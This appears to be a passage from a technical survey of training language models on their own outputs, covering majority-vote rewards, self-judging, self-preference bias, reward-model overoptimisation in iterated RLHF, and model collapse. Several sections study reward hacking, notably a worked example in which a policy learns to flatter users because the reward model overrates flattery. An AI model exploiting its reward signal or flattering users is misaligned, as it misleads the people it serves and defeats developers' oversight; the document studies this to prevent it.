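| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer key, about 20% of rewards reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Answer key, about 20% reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Answer key, about 30% reversed according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| A separate reward model | Not applicable | 0.982 |
| Response length alone | Not applicable | −0.415 |

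(The value above 1 comes from sampling error.) Reversing a fifth of the rewards at random did not measurably worsen the direction of the update, but reversing the same fraction by a rule nearly ruined it. The rule took the reward away from the longest correct responses and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones. Majority votes were safe because their errors were specific to individual questions. On all five models measured, which came from two families, the update direction produced by majority votes was indistinguishable from the one produced by the answer key.

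This suggests several conditions for using votes. The model's errors must not share a pattern, such as a common misconception. The batch must be large and varied. On the main model, the useful signal began to dominate at roughly 40 to 50 questions. The votes should come from the current model, and training should not repeat the same questions so often that their errors accumulate.

The runs that collapsed failed to meet at least one of these conditions. Shafayat and colleagues used only 16 questions per update. Rahman and colleagues used 64, but by step 846 their model had probably seen each of its 1,024 questions about 50 times. Wang and colleagues planned 240 passes through 30 problems. These runs fit the explanation but don't confirm it, because they also used different models and questions of different difficulty.

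Wilson and colleagues' training run was too short to rule out a later collapse. It lasted 26 steps of 256 questions, or about 6,700 questions. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, which did collapse, accuracy peaked after between 6,400 and 9,600 questions. In Wilson and colleagues' run, the errors from successive updates were also slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would have. The model's token entropy rose sharply after step 15, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse what followed.

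Even over this short run, training with the answer key worked better than training with voting. The difference was fairly small for single responses to MATH-500, whose accuracy rose by 26.2 points with the answer key and 23.7 with voting. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 responses rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting, compared with 84.5% with the answer key. Voting therefore mostly taught the model to reach its existing majority answer in one attempt, though it also corrected some majority answers. Of the 66 hardest-level problems that the original model's vote got wrong, the vote of the model trained with voting got 13 right, about three times as many as expected from new samples alone.

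### Saved votes and fresh votes

Experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether to repeat the vote during training. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question and trained on those saved answers. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes, and performance was about the same. Wilson and colleagues compared fresh votes from a model that had trained for 20 steps with votes from the original model. The original model's votes were nearly as accurate, with a correct majority on 33% of questions compared with 35%, but they delivered only 63% of the useful update, compared with 98% for fresh votes.

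These findings are compatible because one study followed whole training runs and the other measured the update at a single point. A smaller update in roughly the right direction slows training but does not make it unstable. Using votes saved from the original model also removes the incentive to give every question the same answer, because a model that always answered 0 would be rewarded only where the original model's majority answer was 0.

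The model probably learns faster from fresh votes in a short run on varied questions, but saved votes look safer for a long run without an answer key. Neither choice removes errors that the model makes consistently across many questions.

### Grading its own responses

Voting needs a final answer that a program can compare, so it does not suit essays or advice. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had the model act as its own judge instead. They started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on human-written conversations and on examples of how to grade responses. Each round then worked as follows:

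1. The model writes four responses to a new prompt.
2. The same model grades each response from 0 to 5, using written instructions.
3. The highest-graded and lowest-graded responses form a preference pair.
4. Direct preference optimisation on many such pairs produces the model that writes and grades in the next round.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with its own, the win rate rose from 9.9% before the first round of preference training to 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. The model's agreement with human rankings when judging responses also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%. Over the same period, its average response more than doubled in length. AI judges often favour longer responses, so length may explain part of the increase in win rate.

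Researchers later tried to improve the model's judging as well as its answers. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu and colleagues had the model compare its own judgements and trained it on the better ones. The win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same benchmark rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes other versions that try to keep the grades consistent between rounds, or that apply the method to models that process images.

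The reward can also be the model's confidence in its next tokens instead of a written grade, but this has been less reliable than voting. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, it led to collapse in every setting, including with the mathematics-specialised model that voting had improved.

### Separating self-preference from quality

Language models tend to favour their own writing when they act as judges. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng fine-tuned models to become better or worse at recognising their own summaries of news articles. The models that recognised their own summaries more accurately also preferred them more strongly.

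A preference for one's own work is not always a bias, because the work may be better. Wataoka and colleagues, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), use human preferences to tell the two apart. In comparisons between the judge's own response and another model's, they define the bias as

P(judge picks its own | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other | people prefer the other).

Suppose people prefer the judge's response in 100 comparisons and the other model's in another 100. If the judge agrees with them 90 times in the first group and 60 times in the second, the bias is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. An unbiased judge whose responses were better would win more comparisons but agree with people equally often in both groups.

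Another approach is to use questions with checkable answers, as Chen, Wei and colleagues did in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025). They found that much of stronger models' self-preference was justified, because their answers were more often correct. But when these models were wrong, they favoured their own answers more strongly than weaker models did. Writing out their reasoning before judging reduced this bias.

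These tests compare text from different models, but in self-judging, the model wrote every candidate. If it added half a point to every score, the ranking would stay the same. The bias therefore affects training only if the judge favours some of the model's responses over others for reasons unrelated to quality.

Wataoka and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text to which the judge assigns a high probability, whether or not the judge had written it. When a model judges its own responses, this bias would favour the most typical ones. Training on those responses would make them more typical still, so the judge in the next round would probably favour them even more.

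It is less certain whether this happens over training rounds. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Xu and colleagues had six models revise their answers repeatedly, without updating their weights, and compared the models' own scores with independent ones. The models increasingly overrated their work, and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias. When Yuan and colleagues updated the weights, their judge's agreement with people improved, but they did not measure self-preference directly.

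### What the theoretical guarantee covers

Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model. Their reward is not a written grade. It is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to the response:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x).

This is an extreme case of the preference for familiar text, since the model's most probable response always gets the highest score.

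In each round, the model samples n pairs of responses and trains to increase this reward without moving far from its current weights. The guarantee limits the share of prompts on which the model is still unsure after T rounds, meaning that its own most likely response has a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that share is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ].

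| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ₀ | The average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the starting model's most likely response |
| c | The lowest probability that the most likely response has on any prompt in any round |
| γ | The smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the runner-up |

The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero in every round, that the model can represent the ideal result of each update, and that each update is small.

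The second term in the brackets represents the effect of the starting model, and it shrinks with every round. With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 100, the term is 10 after one round, 3.0 after two and 0.9 after three. A starting model's low confidence therefore matters less with each round, if the assumptions hold.

Fu and colleagues' result explains why the process settles down, but it guarantees only confidence, not correct answers. In the voting example, a model that ended up giving the wrong answer 99.9% of the time would satisfy the guarantee. They acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself and do not fit it to outside preferences.

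The bound is also very weak for long responses. If the most likely response has 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in a trillion. With γ and δ close to 1, the model would need more than 100 billion samples per round before the bound fell below 100%. The theory is more informative about short answers than about the open-ended writing for which Yuan and colleagues designed their method.

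### Adding an outside check

Some remedies change how the model's own votes count. Wang and colleagues weaken the updates from questions where the vote is close, because those votes depend most on chance. Their method matched or beat the best existing one in 24 of 30 cases, but it collapsed on AIME 2025 with two of the five models. It also gives more weight to a large wrong majority than to a narrow one.

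*Co-rewarding* (2025) gives the model two wordings of the same question and uses its answers to one to check its answers to the other. In the paper's own experiments, this kept the votes accurate on three Qwen models, while the accuracy of ordinary voting fell sharply. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, an earlier version of the method did better than ordinary voting in only two of 30 cases. Rewording can expose only errors that depend on how the question is phrased.

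Running code provides evidence that does not depend on agreement among solutions. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a language model turns each solution into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. A solution gets extra votes if the program's output matches its final answer, and one vote otherwise.

Suppose six of ten solutions give the wrong answer and four give the right one, and a verified solution counts as five votes. If two of the right solutions pass the check and none of the wrong ones do, the right answer wins by 12 votes to 6. If two wrong solutions also pass, the wrong answer wins by 14 to 12. A wrong solution can pass because the program that checks it follows the solution's own reasoning. The program can catch an arithmetic slip, but if the solution misreads the problem, the program may repeat the mistake.

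Tool checks improved on ordinary voting for each of five models, by 1.5 to 2.9 points averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had the largest gain on a single benchmark, rising from 15.8% to 20.8% accuracy on AIME 2024. The improvements are useful but modest, given that the method must write and run a program for every solution.

Self-judging can use a similar check if the developer trains the judge on cases with known answers. In *J1* (2025), Whitehouse and colleagues gave the judge pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and rewarded it for choosing the correct one and for making the same choice in either order. For ordinary requests, they created the worse response by having a model answer an altered version of the request. The judge's training labels therefore don't depend on its own verdicts, but it still has to apply what it learned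 to responses that nobody can check.

A small set of problems with known answers can help even if the developer uses it only to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their hard collection, about 170 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the separate competition tests peaked at almost the same step, so stopping there preserved nearly all of the model's gains.

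## Reward models trained on samples from the policy

In self-voting and self-judging, the model evaluates its own responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains a separate reward model on comparisons made by outside judges. These are usually people, although Constitutional AI uses a language model for some comparisons. Their judgements are a strong external signal, but they cover only responses sampled from a snapshot of the policy, and training then moves the policy towards responses unlike those.

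### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model r usually learns from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning paired comparisons into ratings. For two responses, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x, it assumes that

P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

The reward model's score differences are converted to probabilities in the same way as in Constitutional AI's preference model. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. The reward model also scores kinds of responses that never appeared in the comparisons, but those scores are extrapolations.

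Reinforcement learning then trains the policy π to maximise the average, over its own responses, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where π_ref is usually the model from which reinforcement learning started. The second term averages to β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). It penalises the policy for moving away from the kind of responses on which the reward model trained, and β sets the size of the penalty.

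### How accuracy falls while the reward model stays the same

Suppose a reward model judges ordinary answers correctly 95% of the time, but flattering answers only 60%. The policy snapshot that generated its training data flattered the user in 2% of answers. After reinforcement learning, the policy flatters the user in 40%.

| | Calculation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% | 94.3% |
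| After | 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 60% | 81.0% |

The reward model's error rate has risen from 5.7% to 19%, although the model has not changed. A developer who re-tested it on the original comparisons would still measure 94.3% accuracy.

The policy is also likely to move towards the reward model's mistakes, because training favours high-scoring answers, including those the reward model scores too highly. If the policy fully maximised the penalised reward, the odds of a kind of answer that scored d points more than the rest would be multiplied by e^(d/β). An increase in flattering answers from 2% to 40% multiplies their odds by about 33. With β = 0.05, this requires a lead of only 0.17 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that lead means judges would prefer the flattering answer 54% of the time. If judges actually had no preference, an error of four percentage points could cause the whole shift.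 Real training usually stops well before this optimum.

In 2020, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike called the general problem auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learning system's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. In RLHF, the reward model shapes the policy, which then produces the samples the reward model has to score.

### Early evidence

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from people's comparisons of short video clips. Agents did badly when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, for example, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies.

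Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the problem in language models in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, a smaller model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores peaked and then fell. They called this overoptimisation, and found that increasing the smaller models' size or training them on more comparisons reduced it.

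For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches, using its latest chat models to write new responses so that the reward model stayed accurate on them. It gathered more than a million comparisons over the project, which few developers can afford.

### Four rounds of fresh comparisons

Researchers call the repeated process iterated RLHF. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how best to run it, using a small policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges, so they could measure the true score throughout.

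In each of the four rounds, the researchers collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. They set β to only 0.0001, which left the policy almost free to exploit the reward model.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | Newest round only | Much better than a single round |
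| | A sample from all rounds, the same size as one round | Slightly better than newest only |
| | All rounds pooled | Best |
| Reward for the policy | Newest reward model only | As good as most combinations |
| | Average or lowest score from all the reward models | Little gain with small reward models, more with larger ones |
| | One model with the average of all their weights | Little gain |
| Policy at the start of a round | The original fine-tuned model | Most reliable |
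| | Partway between the last round's start and end | Steady improvement, but from a lower level |
| | The last round's final policy | Could not recover from overoptimisation |

In the first round, true scores fell sharply below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at that divergence, whichever comparisons their reward model used. Pooling helped most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200.

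However, pooling also gives the reward model more data. By the fourth round, the pooled version had comparisons from four rounds and the newest-only version had them from one. Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage to this extra data. They did not test a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons from the first policy alone, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of fresh comparisons from the benefit of more comparisons.

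Old comparisons may also be useful when the policy restarts from the original model, because it begins by writing like that model. The newest comparisons come from the end of the previous round, while pooled data covers both the beginning and the end of the policy's training. This would explain why a sample from all rounds did slightly better than the same amount of data from the newest round alone.

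Combining reward models was less useful than pooling their data. But with 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, both averaging the scores and taking the lowest one came close to pooling by the fourth round. Taking the lowest score requires running every reward model trained so far, and a response has to score well on all of them.

The results depended heavily on the starting policy. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Their responses had also become less varied, which gave reinforcement learning few different responses to learn from. Starting partway between the previous policy and the original model helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting from the original model avoids these problems but discards what the previous policy learned,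 except for what the reward model retains.

Gains became smaller after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four under every design. Average scores partly hid this overoptimisation, but the whole distribution of scores showed the gap between the reward model and the true standard widening again at high divergences in every round. Human judges would also be less consistent than the simulated one, so these results may overstate what 1,000 comparisons can correct.

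### Reweighting old comparisons

A cheaper idea is to keep the old comparisons and count some of them more heavily. Importance weighting multiplies each example's contribution by

weight = (probability under the current policy) / (probability under the old snapshot).

In the flattery example, 1,000 labelled answers from the old snapshot would include about 980 ordinary and 20 flattering ones.

| Kind of answer | Number | Weight | Total weight |
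|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980 | 0.60 / 0.98 = 0.61 | 600 |
| Flattering | 20 | 0.40 / 0.02 = 20 | 400 |

The weighted data now has the right mix, but 20 answers carry 40% of the weight. The usual measure of how much information is left is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (980 × 0.61² + 20 × 20²) ≈ 1,000,000 / 8,367 ≈ 120.

The 1,000 answers are therefore worth about as much as 120 fresh ones.

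The problem is worse for comparisons, because each contains two answers and their weights multiply. If the two answers are independent, a pair of flattering answers has a weight of 400, and 1,000 old comparisons would contain 0.4 such pairs on average. We calculate that the effective sample size falls to about 14.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied importance weighting to language models. They give a theoretical reason for it. A reward model that is too simple to match the judges everywhere will fit best where its data lies, much as a straight line fitted to part of a curve is accurate only near that part. Even unlimited comparisons from the old snapshot would then produce the wrong reward model for the current policy. Their method works in stages:

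1. Train a reward model on the original comparisons, and train the policy on 100,000 sampled responses.
2. Weight each original comparison by how much more or less likely its two responses have become under the current policy.
3. Retrain the reward model on the weighted comparisons, without new responses or labels.
4. Continue training the policy, with the KL penalty now measured from the current policy instead of the original one.

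An 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the judges. The table gives the share of responses that it preferred to a reference answer.

| Policy and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
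| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, though the largest, for Pythia 2.8B, is partly due to an unusually weak baseline, since direct preference optimisation without a reward model reached 64.8%. A version with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge also improved, from 57.0% to 70.4%. Only the first row is an average over several random seeds.

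The weighting probably did not cause most of this. Raw weights vary so widely that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so a comparison whose responses had become 10²⁰ times more likely would count only about 1.05 times as much. They suggest that this exponent roughly averages the probability ratio over the tokens of a 106-token response, but averaging would require an exponent closer to 0.01.

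Their ablations, with one seed each, point the same way.

| Pythia 1B, summaries | Preferred to reference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| With a reset of the optimiser and value estimates | 60.0% |
| With the KL penalty measured from the newer policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, while keeping the original reward model, accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. In another set of runs, changing the exponent had no consistent effect. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, respectively. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would have been a useful control, because part of the remaining 4.2 points could come from retraining itself.

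The method is still attractive when new labels are too expensive. It lengthened one training run by only about a fifth, from 549 to 653 minutes. But the developer must be able to compute how likely the old snapshot was to write each response, so the method cannot use comparisons of responses from unknown models. Results also levelled off, at 74.4% after four stages and 74.9% after five.

### Training the reward model alongside the policy

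Some researchers update the reward model during reinforcement learning without consulting a judge. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) takes a reward model trained on older responses and continually adapts it to the policy's current ones, and reports faster training and better true rewards. Three other methods create new preference labels, and each needs a rule for deciding which response is better.

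| Method | Response that the reward model learns to prefer |
|---|---|
| SAVE | Any response that it already scores above its expected score for the prompt |
| R2M | The response in a group that it already scores highest |
| Mutual-Taught | The newer policy's response over the older policy's |

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced SAVE in *The Flip Side of RLHF*. Its reward model has a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Responses that score well above this prediction become positive examples, those that score well below it become negative examples, and SAVE discards the rest. The reward model trains on these examples before it scores the same responses for the policy update.

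SAVE raised average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks from 76.0% to 76.7% with one policy and to 77.3% with a stronger one. More training on ordinary, fixed comparisons reached 76.4%, and SAVE with policies that never changed reached 76.4% and 76.5%. Using a changing policy instead of a fixed one therefore added 0.3 to 0.8 points. Simpler rules did not help. Pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one gave 76.0% and 76.1%, and replacing the learned prediction with the group's actual average lowered accuracy to about 69%.

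These benchmarks contain fixed responses, so they do not measure whether the reward model got better at judging what the policy currently writes. The policy results are more relevant. On Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests, the stronger policy won 31.9% of comparisons before training and 30.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A new policy trained with the improved reward model won 33.9%. Wang and colleagues used AI judges throughout, and their models had at most 4 billion parameters.

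*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the activations it produces as it processes a response. After each policy update, R2M trains a small part of the reward model on new pairs of high-scored and low-scored responses. Huang and colleagues report gains of 2.9% to 6.1% in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. When the SAVE researchers tested R2M on two other policies, the gains on the same measure were only 0.3 and 1.1 points.

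Late in training, the responses in a group become similar and receive nearly the same score, so R2M also trains the reward model to spread out its scores. This restores a usable reward, but if the responses really are equally good, the reward model has to base the difference in scores on something other than quality. SAVE gives this as the reason that pairing the highest and lowest scores failed in its own tests.

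In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) train the reward model to prefer the newer policy's responses to the older policy's. They reason that the newer policy was trained to score better, so its responses should usually be better. They updated the policy, Llama 3 8B Instruct, then the reward model, then the policy again. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after its first update and to 54.1% after its second. Three rounds of preference optimisation without reward-model updates reached 47.2%.

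The assumption fails if the policy has overoptimised. In the flattery example, suppose each pair contains one answer from the old policy and one from the new. Among pairs with one flattering and one ordinary answer, the flattering one would come from the new policy 97% of the time, and the reward model would learn that judges prefer flattery. Shi and colleagues filter out pairs in which the newer response scores much lower, but the scores come from the reward model that the policy has just learned to exploit, so such a filter would not remove the flattering answers.

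All three methods can make a reward model more consistent on new responses, but none gives it new evidence about what judges want, so a feedback loop can strengthen a mistaken preference. A related method samples several responses to a prompt and labels those with the most common meaning as better. It failed in Ackermann and colleagues' tests, where their own implementation scored 57.1% on Pythia 1B summaries, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

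### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that this can select the wrong one. The researchers trained judges of up to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained policies on fresh pairs of the policies' own stories, keeping each judge fixed.

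The reference standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with it on existing stories more often than verdict-only judges did. But the verdict-only judges trained the better policy, by the same standard, in seven of eight matched comparisons. Extra training could also make a judge less useful, as when a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a stronger policy than its later version with 82.3% accuracy.

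Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak. In one run, the policy's Elo rating, which is based on wins against other policies, rose to 803 and then fell to 501. A policy that learned from an untrained judge finished higher, at 542. Across the eight comparisons, policies with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points from their peak, and those with verdict-only judges lost 60.

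Raychev and colleagues did not establish why. The two kinds of judge differed in their training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The reference judge also gave only verdicts, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges. When a different model compared some of the stories, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80, which is consistent with no difference. The safer finding is that accuracy on old stories did not predict how a judge would perform once the policy started to change.

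Larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best results came from the 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge.

### Whether the reward model should come from the policy's family

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for matching the reward model to the policy. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Reasonably accurate reward models from the Tulu line raised its average score on nine tests from 54.1 to about 60, and among these, a higher score on the paper's benchmark made little difference. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct scored higher on the benchmark but often failed to improve the policy.

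"Family" has a narrow meaning in this experiment, because Tulu and Llama Instruct share the same pretrained model and differ only in later training. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning.

The mismatch mattered much less when the policy stayed fixed. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from the same Tulu model, and benchmark scores predicted the results well (correlation 0.87). Choosing among 16 ordinary responses puts far less optimization pressure on a reward model than training a policy for thousands of updates to raise its score. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

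The source of a reward model's training responses may matter more than the source of its weights. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) trained Llama-based reward models for a Qwen policy, so the model families differed in every condition. The policy won 26.8% of comparisons when the reward model was trained on the policy's own responses, and 22.4% when it was trained on responses from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but did not improve the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The researchers suspect that Gemini's responses taught the reward model surface features that the AI judge favored.

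There is also an argument for choosing another family. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, so a reward model from the policy's own family may overlook some of the policy's faults. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) argues that a scorer from the same family can only reweight outputs that are already likely under the policy, while one from another family adds independent information. That method uses a language model's own predictions as the reward, with no human comparisons, so it does not directly contradict the Tulu result. On present evidence, a developer training a reward model would do best to start with a model from the policy's own lineage, collect comparisons of the policy's own responses, and then check the outcome with a model from a different family.

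### Responses that the policy no longer writes

New comparisons can correct the reward model's errors only on the kinds of responses the policy still produces. Suppose the original policy sometimes told users bluntly that they were wrong, and the reward model mistakenly scored those answers too low. Reinforcement learning then makes them rare, perhaps one in 10,000. A new round of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses, so there is an 82% chance that it includes no blunt answers, in which case the judges cannot indicate that they prefer them.

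The mistake remains in the reward model, but the model's measured accuracy on new comparisons can still be excellent because those comparisons no longer include the responses that would expose the mistake.

A habit that appears in nearly every response is just as hard to correct. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. If pairs of stories are drawn independently from that policy, only about 11% will contain one story with the line and one without. If 99.9% of stories began with the line, only 0.2% of pairs would. When both stories have the line, the judge's choice gives no information about whether the line is good.

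Importance weighting makes this problem worse. It gives an old comparison less weight as its responses become rarer under the current policy, so it discounts the examples that show what the policy has lost. Pooling keeps those examples at full weight. But if the reward model scored blunt corrections wrongly because the original data contained too few of them, pooling the same data will not be enough.

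The developer then has to show the judges the missing responses again, for instance by pairing the current policy's answers with answers from an older snapshot or ones written on request. Correcting the reward model may still not bring the behaviour back, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy samples. The developer can restart from the original model, which still writes such answers, as Wolf and colleagues did, or fine-tune the current policy on a few examples before resuming reinforcement learning.

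## What repeated rounds do to a model

A developer can repeat any of these methods indefinitely, each time probing the latest model, building new targets and training on them. The outcome depends largely on how much of a deviation each round passes on to the next. Suppose a model flatters users slightly more than the developer wants. The excess soon disappears if each round halves it, but if each round multiplies it by one and a half, barely noticeable flattery can grow until it dominates the model's responses.

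### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result from using it, repeated retraining is

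θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ).

A stable point is a model that already has the lowest possible loss on the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Self-training fits this description if D(θ), the data produced by a model with parameters θ, is the set of targets built from that model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

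ε < γ / β.

Each round multiplies the distance between the model and the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change. The strong convexity γ is the least the loss curves upward around its minimum.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example with one parameter, θ. The data are a single value, z = εθ, and with the example's constants β and γ both set to 1, the loss is θ²/2 − θz. For a fixed z, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each round multiplies θ by ε.

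| Round | θ when ε = 0.75 | θ when ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 3.38 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 57.7 |

Language models do not meet the theorem's conditions. Many different settings of a network's weights give the same predictions, so the loss cannot curve upward in every direction. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which is false if the developer keeps data from earlier rounds. Some targets also change abruptly, because a tiny change in the model can reverse a majority vote or move a question across an abstention threshold. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

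Without these conditions, retraining is not guaranteed to converge, but it still may. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some losses that are not convex in the weights, using different assumptions about how the data respond to the model.

### A stable point can be a bad one

In the converging example above, retraining leads to the worst possible model. A model's loss on the data it produces is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is 0 at the stable point and lower everywhere else. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to people in an echo chamber, whose ideas may sound right only to one another.

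In self-training, even the lowest possible loss on the model's own data can be a bad sign. In *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) repeatedly updated GPT-2 on text it had just generated. Its loss on that text fell almost to zero, while its loss on human-written text rose. One run ended in pure repetition after 133 updates, and larger models collapsed sooner. A model that only repeats itself can predict its own output almost perfectly, just as a model that answers 0 to every question always matches its own majority answer.

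### Losing variety by chance

Suppose a developer draws n values from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), fits a new curve to them, draws n values from the new curve and repeats. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, which tends to be slightly too small. After t rounds, its expected value is

(1 − 1/n)ᵗ × the original variance.

With n = 100, an average of about 60% of the variance remains after 50 rounds and less than 1% after 500. By our calculation, a typical run keeps about 37% after 50 rounds. The average is higher because a few runs have unusually high variance.

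The standard correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the expected variance constant, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero in practically every run. This happens because random gains and losses multiply, so a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance. Larger samples slow the loss. If each round's data replace the previous round's, the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to prevent the loss altogether, according to *Context Collapse* (2026).

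Shumailov and colleagues popularized the term "model collapse" for this kind of decline in generative models, which tend to lose rare content first. Checking whether outputs are correct may not reveal the decline. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained successive language models on logic expressions, whose correctness a program can check. The outputs remained correct but became less diverse, and fresh data slowed the loss of diversity without stopping it.

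### Keeping the old data

Many early experiments on model collapse discarded the old data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the data. They trained small language models on children's stories, had each model write a new dataset of the same size, and trained a new model either on the latest dataset alone or on all the data so far. The error on held-out stories rose from round to round when models trained on the latest dataset alone, but stayed level or fell when they trained on all the data.

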